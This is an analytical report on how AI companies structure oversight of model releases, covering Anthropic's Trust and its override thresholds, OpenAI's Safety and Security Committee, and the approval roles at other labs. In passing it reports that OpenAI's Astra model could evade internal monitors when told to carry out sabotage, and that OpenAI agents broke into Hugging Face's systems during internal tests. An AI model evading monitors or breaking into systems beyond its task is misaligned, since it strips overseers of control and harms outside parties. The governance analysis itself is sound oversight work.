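The staff's consent is still not fully independent. Anthropic's leaders influence who can vote because they decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss. Employees with shares in the company also lose money when it delays a release. According to Rijo, an employee who goes to work for a rival loses the Class E stock. This keeps competitors out of the vote, but it also excludes people who left for another AI company because they thought Anthropic had become careless. A secret ballot would make the staff's consent more independent, as would letting former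 employees vote for a fixed period.

A practical reason to give employees a formal role is that they can have power without one. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had no right to vote on the board's decision, but they overturned it by threatening to leave. A voting rule sets a threshold and a procedure for using that power. Employees could still threaten to leave, so trustees at Anthropic would have to consider both the vote and the threat.

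The founders may also have a smaller override that requires no stockholder vote. Ortutay reports that the seventh director needs the nominating committee's consent, and Zinner's chart of the final prospectus supports this by showing an additional approval requirement for one of the Trust's four seats. By refusing consent, the committee could deny the Trust a dependable majority without dissolving it. Before the sale, loops noticed signs of a private voting agreement that included the Trust and might have bound it to appoint directors in certain ways. An evaluator should read such contracts along with the amendment rules, since a promise about appointments can weaken the Trust without changing its formal powers.

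### How many votes an override would take

The founders' 50.1% makes a supermajority easier to reach if the rule counts all general votes together. Suppose changing the Trust still took 85% of those votes. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from the 49.9 that belong to Class A stock, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

This calculation counts only the founders' Class F share, but they also own nearly 1.7 billion Class A shares, by Lichtenberg's figures. Of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares, at least a third are Class N, counting the stakes of Amazon, Google and the company's own Public Benefit Fund. That leaves at most about 11.4 billion Class A shares, so the founders own about 15% of the class. This adds 7.4 percentage points to their share of the general vote, for a total of about 57.5%.

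| Votes required | Share of other holders needed if founders have 50.1% | Share needed if founders have 57.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 41% |
| 85% | 70% | 65% |

The founders' combined voting power may be even higher. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, so giving shares to a charity does not always transfer the votes.

Low turnout, by contrast, makes an override harder. The old certificate measured the threshold against all outstanding votes, so not voting had the same effect as voting against. If only 80% of the other holders took part, the founders with 57.5% would need about 81% of the votes those holders cast. If fewer than about 65% took part, an override would be impossible. Companies with many small stockholders often struggle to get them to vote, so an 85% rule would protect the Trust better than it first appears.

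The founders also have to agree with each other. If they did not, the Class F votes would follow the split among Class A stockholders, and an override would need roughly 85% of the Class A votes.

Investors may not matter, however, for the route that Mowshowitz reported. If the founders and employees vote as two separate groups, the 70% figure describes people whose votes do not count. For illustration, if 6,000 employees had one vote each and two-thirds had to agree, an override would take four founders and 4,000 employees, and 2,001 employees could prevent it. Public stockholders could not start or stop it, so applying the old percentage to the new shares would not show who controls an override.

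### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share lapses once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Five founders must therefore leave before the group loses its special vote. With three left, two people could decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote. A designer worried about concentrated power could end the share earlier, or require a larger proportion of the original founders to agree as their number falls.

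After the lapse, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms. Its seven seats would be divided into two groups of two and one of three. KSL notes that most large American companies have moved from staggered terms to electing every director each year.

Staggering will make little difference to control while the Trust elects four directors, because a buyer who won all three other seats would still be in the minority. It would matter much more if the Class T share had also ended and ordinary stockholders elected the whole board. A buyer could then win only two or three seats a year and would need two annual elections to gain a majority. That delay would give the company time to find another buyer or persuade stockholders to change their minds.

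It could also make the Trust's own job harder. Under Delaware law, stockholders can generally remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Choosing to release a dangerous model might not count as cause. So the trustees' power to dismiss directors over a difference in judgment depends on whether the certificate exempts the Trust's directors from that rule.

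Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending or passing to another holder. KSL reports that the company explained this in the filing as a wish to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the share ends, someone else must elect four directors, whereas a new holder who receives it with its rights intact would control those seats immediately. The directors would still have a duty to the public benefit purpose after a transfer, but the new holder could choose directors with a much weaker idea of what that duty requires.

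The old certificate made such a change hard to impose. AI Lab Watch read it as keeping the Class T stock in existence until the Trust itself decided to convert it, and as forbidding Anthropic to take away the Trust's powers in the meantime. AI Lab Watch acknowledged the tension between this reading and the clause that let a supermajority amend those powers. A designer should state which of two such clauses prevails, so that a court doesn't have to settle the question during a dispute over a dangerous model.

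Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. If the override depends on the founders' agreement, their departure could also remove the easiest way to correct the trustees. Morley and colleagues would welcome part of that change, since they wanted the commitment to strengthen over time. But it also brings back the original worry about overseers nobody can remove, when Anthropic's models may be far more powerful. A replacement override should be ready before the Class F share lapses.

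### Whether an unused override still deters

An override can influence trustees even if nobody ever invokes it. Trustees might want to replace two directors who support an early release, but expect the founders and employees to respond by dissolving the Trust. They may then ask for extra tests instead, or say nothing. The public would see a cooperative Trust and an unused override, even though the trustees had backed down for fear that the Trust would be dissolved.

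Trustees who agreed with management would leave the same public record, so inaction proves very little. Delays are also ambiguous. AI Lab Watch asked why the Trust's first director was not announced until May 2024, when the appointment had been planned for September 2023. Fear of upsetting the founders could explain a delay, but so could a slow search for a qualified candidate.

Better evidence would come from decisions that changed after an objection. The trustees might drop a chosen candidate when the founders complained, or abandon plans to remove a director after hearing that employees would vote against them. Minutes and messages could show whether anyone mentioned a possible override. A former trustee could describe what the group had considered and abandoned.

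Changes in the rules offer another test. If the override deterred the trustees, they should have become bolder after November 2025, when the certificate's thresholds rose, and perhaps more cautious after the founders received the Class F share. The comparison would be rough because, by Zinner's account, the Trust gained the right in February 2026 to elect four directors, and a change in its behavior might reflect that extra power.

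A good reply to the deterrence argument is that a high threshold makes the threat of an override too weak to change an important decision. Suppose the trustees put the chance of a successful override at 2%. Trustees who took their purpose seriously should accept that small risk of losing their future influence in order to stop a model that they believed could kill thousands of people. They also have no shares in Anthropic to lose.

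The reply assumes that the chance of an override stays at 2% whatever the trustees do. In ordinary years, an override is unlikely because nobody has much reason to organize one. If the trustees tried to remove Dario Amodei or stop the company's most valuable release, founders and employees would share a grievance and have a reason to act together. The chance could rise sharply in the cases the Trust exists to handle. The threshold may therefore protect the trustees much less in a crisis than in their routine work.

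A waiting period would reduce that danger. If an override took effect only a year after the vote, the company could still remove trustees who had shown persistently bad judgment, but it could not use the vote to release a disputed model right away. The trustees would keep their powers during that year, and the company would have to publish its reasons at the start. The company could also let stockholders replace individual trustees for misconduct without dissolving the Trust, so that one bad appointment would not put the whole body at risk.

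## Writing a mandate to halt a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can act on a release directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees can affect one only through the directors they elect. The SSC's power comes from several documents written at different times, which leave it unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or the committee may only object to it.

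### From recommendations to a power to halt

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Six months earlier, the board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman sat on the committee with three other directors. The members had 90 days to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards, after which the board would consider their advice and the company would publish an account of the recommendations it adopted. Altman was therefore helping to write advice about his own decisions, and the board could reject that advice.

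Sam Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC became an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that the committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations of new models and to delay launches.

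OpenAI's board granted the new powers through a unanimous written consent dated September 15, 2024, a resolution that all the directors sign instead of voting at a meeting. OpenAI has not published the consent, so outsiders know the powers from summaries. In its summary for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the SSC can delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved", but did not specify who decides that a concern has been resolved. If management makes that decision, it can end the SSC's delay.

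The committee could have lost its role in OpenAI's restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI proposed in December 2024 a separate non-profit devoted to philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety or security. A committee of that non-profit would have had no AI company to oversee. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who represent the public's interest in OpenAI's non-profit, pressed the company to change the plan.

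Under the plan accepted in October 2025, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board rather than the company's. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may observe all meetings of the company's board and board committees.

### The two attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI signed its memorandum with the California Attorney General on October 27, 2025, and the Delaware Department of Justice announced its own conditions the next day. The table compares the memorandum with Delaware's announcement.

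| Subject | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release | The SSC can require safeguards, up to a halt, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds permit release | Same |
| Approval | A contract must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | Not mentioned |
| Company directors | Only the Foundation appoints them; it can also remove them | Same |
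| Safety and security decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission | Same |
| Directors who serve only the Foundation | The SSC chair and at least one other, within a year | At least two, including the chair, within a year |
| Notice to the attorney general | 21 days for some changes; "advance notice" of material changes to the SSC's authority | Advance notice of significant governance changes |
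| Duration | Until both parties agree in writing to end it | Not mentioned |

The Delaware column describes a press announcement, not the full legal statement. The announcement doesn't mention the approval right, but Not For Private Gain cites both states' documents for it, so the announcement may have left it out only because it is a shorter summary.

**The power to halt.** The SSC can stop a model that has passed all of OpenAI's tests, which matters because management writes those tests. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides on them. If the committee could act only when a model crossed a threshold, management could weaken the committee by raising the threshold. The clause also covers measures short of a halt, so members who want another week of testing don't have to stop a release altogether.

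**Power over directors.** If the company ignored a halt, the Foundation could use its Class N stock to replace the company's board. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it generally has no vote.) The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or, apart from some issues of Class B shares, to create other stock with a vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock. The SSC's powers under the memorandum don't depend on that stock, but without it the Foundation would lose its simplest way to make the company obey.

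OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires safety and security decisions to be based only on the company's mission, and this rule also covers the SSC's members. A member who votes to hold back a profitable model therefore doesn't have to weigh the stockholders' losses. But the rule doesn't always favor caution, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and an executive can argue that releasing a useful model serves that mission.

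The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The memorandum requires advance notice of a material change to the SSC's authority but sets no minimum period, so one day might be enough. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who could narrow the committee's authority include people whose decisions it reviews.

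Under the same paragraph, the SSC "will continue to have" the power to halt a release. California could therefore argue that the Foundation may adjust the committee's authority but not abolish that power. OpenAI could reply that a duty to announce material changes implies a right to make them. A careful drafter would have required the attorney general's consent to any change that weakened the power, or at least applied the 21-day period to such a change.

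The memorandum has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. It will still bind OpenAI after the current attorney general leaves office, although a successor could agree to end it.

Experts disagreed about how much these terms would achieve. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought they set out a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified that the SSC formally requested two delays, which weakens Weissman's argument. Bartlett was describing the committee's rights and Weissman the Foundation's past conduct, so both could have been correct in 2025.

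### One model's path to release

Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking ability, shows how the process works. The company released it on September 3, 2026, four weeks after first suspecting it had reached that level. The steps below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and each includes what OpenAI has published about Astra at that step.

1. **Staff measure the model's abilities.** They run automated tests and compile Capabilities Report. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Experts then tried Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.
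2. **The Safety Advisory Group judges the risk level.** It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI announced the Critical rating on September 1.
3. **Staff describe the safeguards.** A Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
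4. **The Safety Advisory Group recommends** whether to accept these safeguards.
5. **The chief executive or a delegate decides.** The remaining risk with Astra included a loss of visibility: OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.
6. **The SSC may intervene.** The committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

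OpenAI's announcements about Astra on August 18, September 1 and September 3 do not mention the SSC or name the person who approved the release. Readers cannot tell from them whether the committee examined the model closely.

OpenAI has also reorganized the staff who carry out the first and third steps. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, but OpenAI disputes this, according to an update in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither disputes that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that these leaders report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

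The next table shows what the framework allows if the people at each stage do nothing.

| Who fails to act | What happens to the release |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive can decide without it |
| Chief executive or delegate | The model stays unreleased |
| SSC | The release goes ahead |
| Board | The release goes ahead |

A model is held back only if the chief executive does not act to release it, so the burden is on the overseers to notice a problem, agree about it and act before the launch.

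### Required approval and the power to intervene

Requiring approval keeps a model unreleased until the overseers say yes, while a power to intervene lets it be released unless they say no. The two arrangements can produce different results only if the committee meets late, lacks some of the evidence or fails to reach a clear decision.

Suppose management sends a four-member committee a long report the night before a launch, and the members split evenly on whether to wait. The tie delays the launch if the company needs the committee's approval, but the launch goes ahead if the committee can only intervene to stop it. The same applies if a member is ill, the report is missing a test, or nobody remembers to send it.

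Requiring the committee's approval also makes managers responsible for gathering the evidence. They have a reason to deliver a complete file early and answer questions quickly, because they can't proceed without approval. If they could proceed unless the committee objected, they would have less reason to volunteer bad news. Members who sign an approval also take responsibility for it, which they could otherwise avoid by claiming not to have known about a problem.

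The disadvantage of requiring approval for every release is the number of releases. OpenAI noted in its framework that it was releasing better models more often than ever. Part-time directors who had to approve every small update would probably start signing without reading, and their approvals would mean little. A company could require approval only for the first model at a new risk level and for any large change in who can use it, and give the committee the power to intervene in everything else.

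Another possibility is a fixed standstill period that begins when management delivers the full reports. The release can go ahead when the period ends unless the committee objects. The committee still has to act to stop a release, but it keeps its chance to object even if the reports arrive late. OpenAI released Astra two days after publicly confirming its rating. Two days would be too short a standstill for part-time members seeing the evidence for the first time.

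The best evidence that OpenAI needs the SSC's approval to release a model is California's phrase "effective approval right", a right the contract was to provide "consistent with current practice". Kolter also refers in his testimony to the committee's "final review" of models, so the committee may in practice review every major release.

But the framework provides only that the SSC "can review" decisions. The word "effective" could also mean that the committee's power to stop a release amounts to approval, because management would not go ahead against its wishes. The right covers company actions relating to safety and security "as described above", and the earlier description refers to "processes and practices" for developing and deploying models. This could mean that the SSC approves the testing rules but not each model that passes them.

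The contract would settle the question. OpenAI had to give it to California's attorney general but has not published it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that the company had not revealed whether the right was still in place. Until the contract is public, an evaluator should credit OpenAI with a strong power to intervene and treat required approval as possible but unproven.

### Advising, appointing and halting

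A company that is choosing a mandate can compare the three main options roughly as follows.

| Mandate | Speed | Information needed | Legal exposure | Likelihood of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Days, but management can ignore the advice | Enough to notice a problem | Low, because advisers decide nothing | High |
| Appoint directors | Weeks or months | Enough to judge people and their records | Moderate, mainly for the choice of directors | Routine for vacancies, rare in a dispute |
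| Halt a release | Hours or days | Detailed test results before the launch | Highest, because members are responsible for the outcome | Moderate, and higher if smaller steps are available |

The information column contains the main argument for appointing directors. Trustees can tell whether a director asks hard questions without understanding how a model might help someone build a weapon, but a committee that can halt a release has to understand the particular model. Without good information, its power to halt a release is worth little more than the power to advise.

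Legal exposure can affect a body's behavior even if nobody ever sues. As Foundation directors, the SSC's members owe duties of loyalty and care to the Foundation and its mission. If they received a clear warning and allowed the release anyway, they would be more legally exposed than outside advisers given the same warning. The rule that they consider only the mission offers them some protection if they halt a release, because it gives stockholders weak grounds to complain. An ordinary company that gave a committee the power to halt releases without such a rule would expose the committee's members to complaints whichever way they decided.

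Oversight bodies are less likely to use a power that causes more disruption. Replacing directors is a public act of distrust, so trustees will put it off. Halting a release is also disruptive, but the SSC can ask for another test first. Kolter testified that requests for more data had delayed models "many other times", in addition to the two formal requests. The SSC would probably use its mandate less if it could only approve or halt a release.

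### Gaps in the drafting

A body with strong power on paper can still be ineffective if its mandate doesn't specify when it must act, how quickly, on what matters, and what explanation it must give. OpenAI's published documents are weak on all four points.

**Undefined triggers.** No event in the framework obliges the SSC to review a model. Even a Critical rating, which has serious consequences for management, does not require the committee to meet. The phrase "safety and security" also has no public definition, although it determines what the approval right covers and in which decisions directors must ignore profit. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. An executive and a committee member could disagree about whether such a contract is a business matter or a security matter.

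An earlier dispute showed how unclear triggers can cause trouble. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and argued that even if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release, Fortune reported. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use of any model rated High for hacking. But a neighboring passage describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to act alone for long periods. That phrase could be read as background or as a second condition that a model must meet before the safeguards apply.

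The rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards is also uncertain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, had already noted that those safeguards were missing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused much of its work on Astra but continued some training and evaluations under stricter controls. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28.

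Not For Private Gain considered these safeguards improvised. OpenAI could answer that it had described them publicly, and that nobody could have specified the right protections for Astra 16 months in advance. That defense is reasonable, but the rule should have named someone other than the developers to decide when the safeguards were good enough to resume work.

The framework sets no deadline for the SSC to receive the reports or respond to them. OpenAI has used a much better rule for alerts from its monitoring system. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The committee's review of a release has the opposite default, so a launch goes ahead despite doubts unless the members act.

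The SSC's mandate does not clearly cover internal use or training. The committee oversees the development and deployment of models, but the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. A halt to training could count as a "mitigation measure", but OpenAI could argue that the committee's power extends only to releases.

OpenAI's agents were in internal tests during the Hugging Face incident, so there was no release to stop. On June 27, 2026, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, its responders connected suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. A mandate limited to releases would have given the overseers no say in that decision.

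The Preparedness Framework applies to some systems that only OpenAI's staff use, and it requires safeguards for Critical models during development. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers released models and covers internal use only in some cases. Since the incident, OpenAI has required models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI is working on a framework to make this a rule. These steps fill much of the gap in management's procedures. They would help the SSC most if the new framework gave it the right to reject the documentation.

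OpenAI's published rules do not require the chief executive to explain a decision to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, or the SSC to explain why it halted a release or allowed it. OpenAI does promise to document the group's reasoning, give employees a summary on request, and publish its reasons for releasing a major model. The SSC could write a complete explanation for the Foundation's board and the attorneys general, and publish a shorter one that omits sensitive details, such as a full account of a cyber weakness that could help attackers.

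A clause that dealt with all four problems could be quite short:

> Once evidence suggests that a model may have reached a High or Critical level, the company must get the committee's written approval before releasing the model, putting it into large-scale internal use or beginning a major new stage of training. Management must deliver the full test and safeguard reports at least ten business days before it needs a decision. If the committee does not decide, the company may not proceed. The committee must record its reasons for approving or refusing, and publish a summary within 30 days.

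Such a clause would give a slow or understaffed committee great power to obstruct, so the company would have to provide staff and let a deputy act for an absent member. The clause would also need an exception for urgent changes that reduce risk, such as repairing a faulty safeguard.

### Changes since the restructuring

The Preparedness Framework still appears to be the April 2025 version, which describes a single board with the SSC under it. There are now two boards, so it is no longer clear which one the framework means when it says "the Board" can reverse a decision. The framework also doesn't mention the SSC's own right to halt a release, so an employee who relied on it would underestimate the committee's authority.

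OpenAI did not correct this when it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The new document refers readers to the old appendix for who decides on deployment. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the newer framework, and the SSC receives material updates "for oversight" rather than for approval.

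On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. When the new framework appears, its section on decisions will deserve as much attention as its technical thresholds, because changing "can review" to "must approve" would strengthen the SSC more than many pages about testing would.

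In September 2026, the Foundation also added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board. According to Stokel-Walker, he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation, and it came about a month before the deadline.

OpenAI's corporate form has not changed since the restructuring, but the company reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the sale. Materially reducing the Class N rights requires the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California. The approval right has less protection because it depends on the contract, which the Foundation and the company can amend between themselves. They must send material amendments to California's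 attorney general "promptly", but can sign them first.

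## Assigning safety decisions to councils, officers and board committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trustees both judge work that other people have done. Before part-time overseers can assess a release, someone has to test the model and build its safeguards, someone else has to decide whether the tests and safeguards are good enough, and a third person should check whether the first two did what they reported. If one executive controls all of this work, the overseers receive only one account of the danger and cannot tell whether to believe it.

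### Owners, checkers and auditors

Many banks use the "three lines of defense" model to divide risk management work. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

Suppose a research team is training a model that may help people make dangerous viruses. The head of research is responsible for that risk, and so has to arrange the tests, pay for the safeguards and answer for the result. A safety department that does not report to the head of research checks this work by setting the standard for the tests and challenging results that look weak. Internal auditors, employees who report to the board, then examine both groups. They might pick five past releases and check whether approval came before launch and whether customers received the model that staff had tested, but they do not repeat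 the virus tests.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and undetected. A board that hears of no problems therefore can't assume there are none, and needs someone to check whether the company's procedures would have found them. Outside evaluators do some of this, but according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), their work is largely confined to narrow technical areas and mostly leaves out a company's own use of a model before release. That omission is serious because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

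Schuett also noted that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it helps only if the individual auditors can recognize a bad practice. The friction is tolerable, because auditors can examine most releases afterward without delaying them. Capture is harder to prevent, and the usual remedy is for a board committee, rather than the chief executive, to hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit. Finding capable auditors may be the hardest problem for an AI company, because few people can tell whether a test failed to bring out some of a model's abilities, and many of them work for the teams under audit or for a competitor.

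Another objection is that extra layers of oversight make the people in each layer careless. Researchers may test less thoroughly if they expect the safety department to catch their mistakes, and the safety department may rely on the auditors. A British parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that the three-lines model had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It also found that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. An AI company can reduce this danger by naming one owner for each risk and giving the checkers the power to stop work.

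### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

**Google DeepMind** is clear about when a release needs approval but vague about who gives it. The April 17 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. Lower "tracked" levels cover significant but less severe harm. Staff assess a new frontier model before its first external release, but may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers.

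If the model has reached a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can't release the model until "the appropriate governance function" approves. Some high-risk uses inside the company need the same approval if the model might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research.

The framework does not identify this function. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures but names no council or officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, called the section "thin" and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgment. Google's February 2025 version was more specific. Its examples of bodies that would approve a response plan included DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and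 Safety Council.

According to Google's *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so it may be the function that the framework leaves unnamed. Google's description of the forum does not list its members or explain what happens when they disagree. The report also describes an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council makes recommendations to the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities, but it does not decide on releases. Its membership means that some directors hear about these subjects outside ordinary board meetings.

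**Microsoft** has put more of the three roles in writing. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff test the company's most advanced models at four points: during the main training run, after it, after later refinement, and before deployment. If a model performs strongly, staff assess it in more depth and rate each dangerous ability low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards, and its rating must fall to medium or below when staff reassess it. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough.

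At Microsoft, internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether outside specialists should test a model. Under the first version of the company's framework, from February 2025, the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates made the final decision on deployment. That version also placed the framework under internal audit and board oversight. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the 2026 update did not change operational policy, so these arrangements should still apply.

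Microsoft also has a Responsible AI Council, led jointly by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Above it, the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees the company's AI policies. Microsoft assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day, which is too many for either group to examine closely. Most were products built on existing models, in which severe risks are less likely to be new. An evaluator mainly needs to know which few releases reach the executives and who picks them.

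Under **Meta's** 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk, with help from other specialists as needed. A "leadership team" could then approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards, but the framework did not name the team's members or give a board committee any part in the decision. Meta published a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026, and an evaluator should check whether it names the decision-makers.

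**xAI**, the developer of Grok, planned in its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* to designate a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks or a loss of control over the model. It did not name the owners or set up a council or board committee to check them. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, so the risk owners now work in a much larger company, under SpaceX's executives and board. The framework predates the merger, so it doesn't establish which of them has the final say on a Grok release.

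### Anthropic's responsible officer and board committee

Anthropic's trustees and directors rely on a process that the company's executives run. The company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires a Responsible Scaling Officer. That post goes back to the policy's first version in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest in December.

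The central document is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Company specialists assess the dangers and write a draft, and colleagues check it for errors and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the criticism. They make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any model development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust.

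The overseers therefore normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. The one exception concerns the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This gives the trustees a direct say in a safety decision, which their power to elect directors does not, but the policy gives them no general veto over releases.

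The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and release decisions, oversees the policy's budget and implementation, and reviews major contracts. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear and is one of the people who receive reports of violations. Combining these jobs speeds up decisions, but it also allows an officer who has approved a doubtful release to rule that the policy permitted it.

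The policy does not bar the officer from also leading research. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone in that position understands the models very well and has the standing to stop a launch. He also has a large financial stake and helps build the products he is supposed to check, so in the three-lines model he both owns the risk and checks it.

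Some outside checks partly make up for this. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review is the closest thing in the policy to an independent audit, but it doesn't cover outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that everyone signed off in the required order without assessing whether the decision was right. The policy also requires a regular internal review but does not specify who conducts it or whether they report to the board.

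The board's safety and risk committee sits above the officer. Its two members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Rohan Sharma, who works on international AI standards, writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) that the prospectus describes the committee as helping to oversee the safety and security of models. Sharma notes that the prospectus also provides for delaying a release or withholding a model from general use.

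Two directors can question the officer in more detail than a full board could. But the scaling policy reserves its approvals for the whole board and does not mention the committee, so the committee's influence on a release appears to depend on persuading others. A two-person committee also has no majority when its members disagree, and if one resigns, the other is left to do the work alone.

The table summarizes the arrangements at the five companies.

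| Company | Who assesses | Who approves | Who watches from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff, with outside experts as needed | An unnamed "governance function"; the Launch Review forum approves model releases | AGI Futures Council, which advises |
| Microsoft | Staff, with outside evaluators where appropriate | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | A board committee and internal audit |
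| Meta (2025 framework) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | An unnamed leadership team | No body named |
| xAI (2025 framework) | Planned risk owners | No body named | No body named |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust in one case | Board, its safety and risk committee, and the Trust |

### One borderline result under two procedures

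To see how much these differences matter, suppose Google and Anthropic each have a new model that might help people make a biological weapon. Volunteers with basic training get further in planning the work with the model than without it. Specialists disagree about whether the gain would matter in a real laboratory. A competitor already sells a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

At Google, the result crosses an alert threshold, a warning line that should trip before a model reaches the critical level. Staff and experts then assess how close the model is to that level. They have three main options:

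- **The model has reached neither level.** The framework treats the risk as acceptable. If the model is still far from the critical level, Google may respond by updating the alert threshold.
- **The model has reached the tracked level.** Staff assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and the governance function must accept it before an external release.
- **The model has reached the critical level.** The governance function must also have a safety case in front of it.

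In the last two cases, staff may count the competitor's model as a reason to release Google's, since a release adds less danger if a similar model is already on sale. Google lists this among the ordinary factors in an assessment, and staff who use it do not have to refer the decision to anyone more senior.

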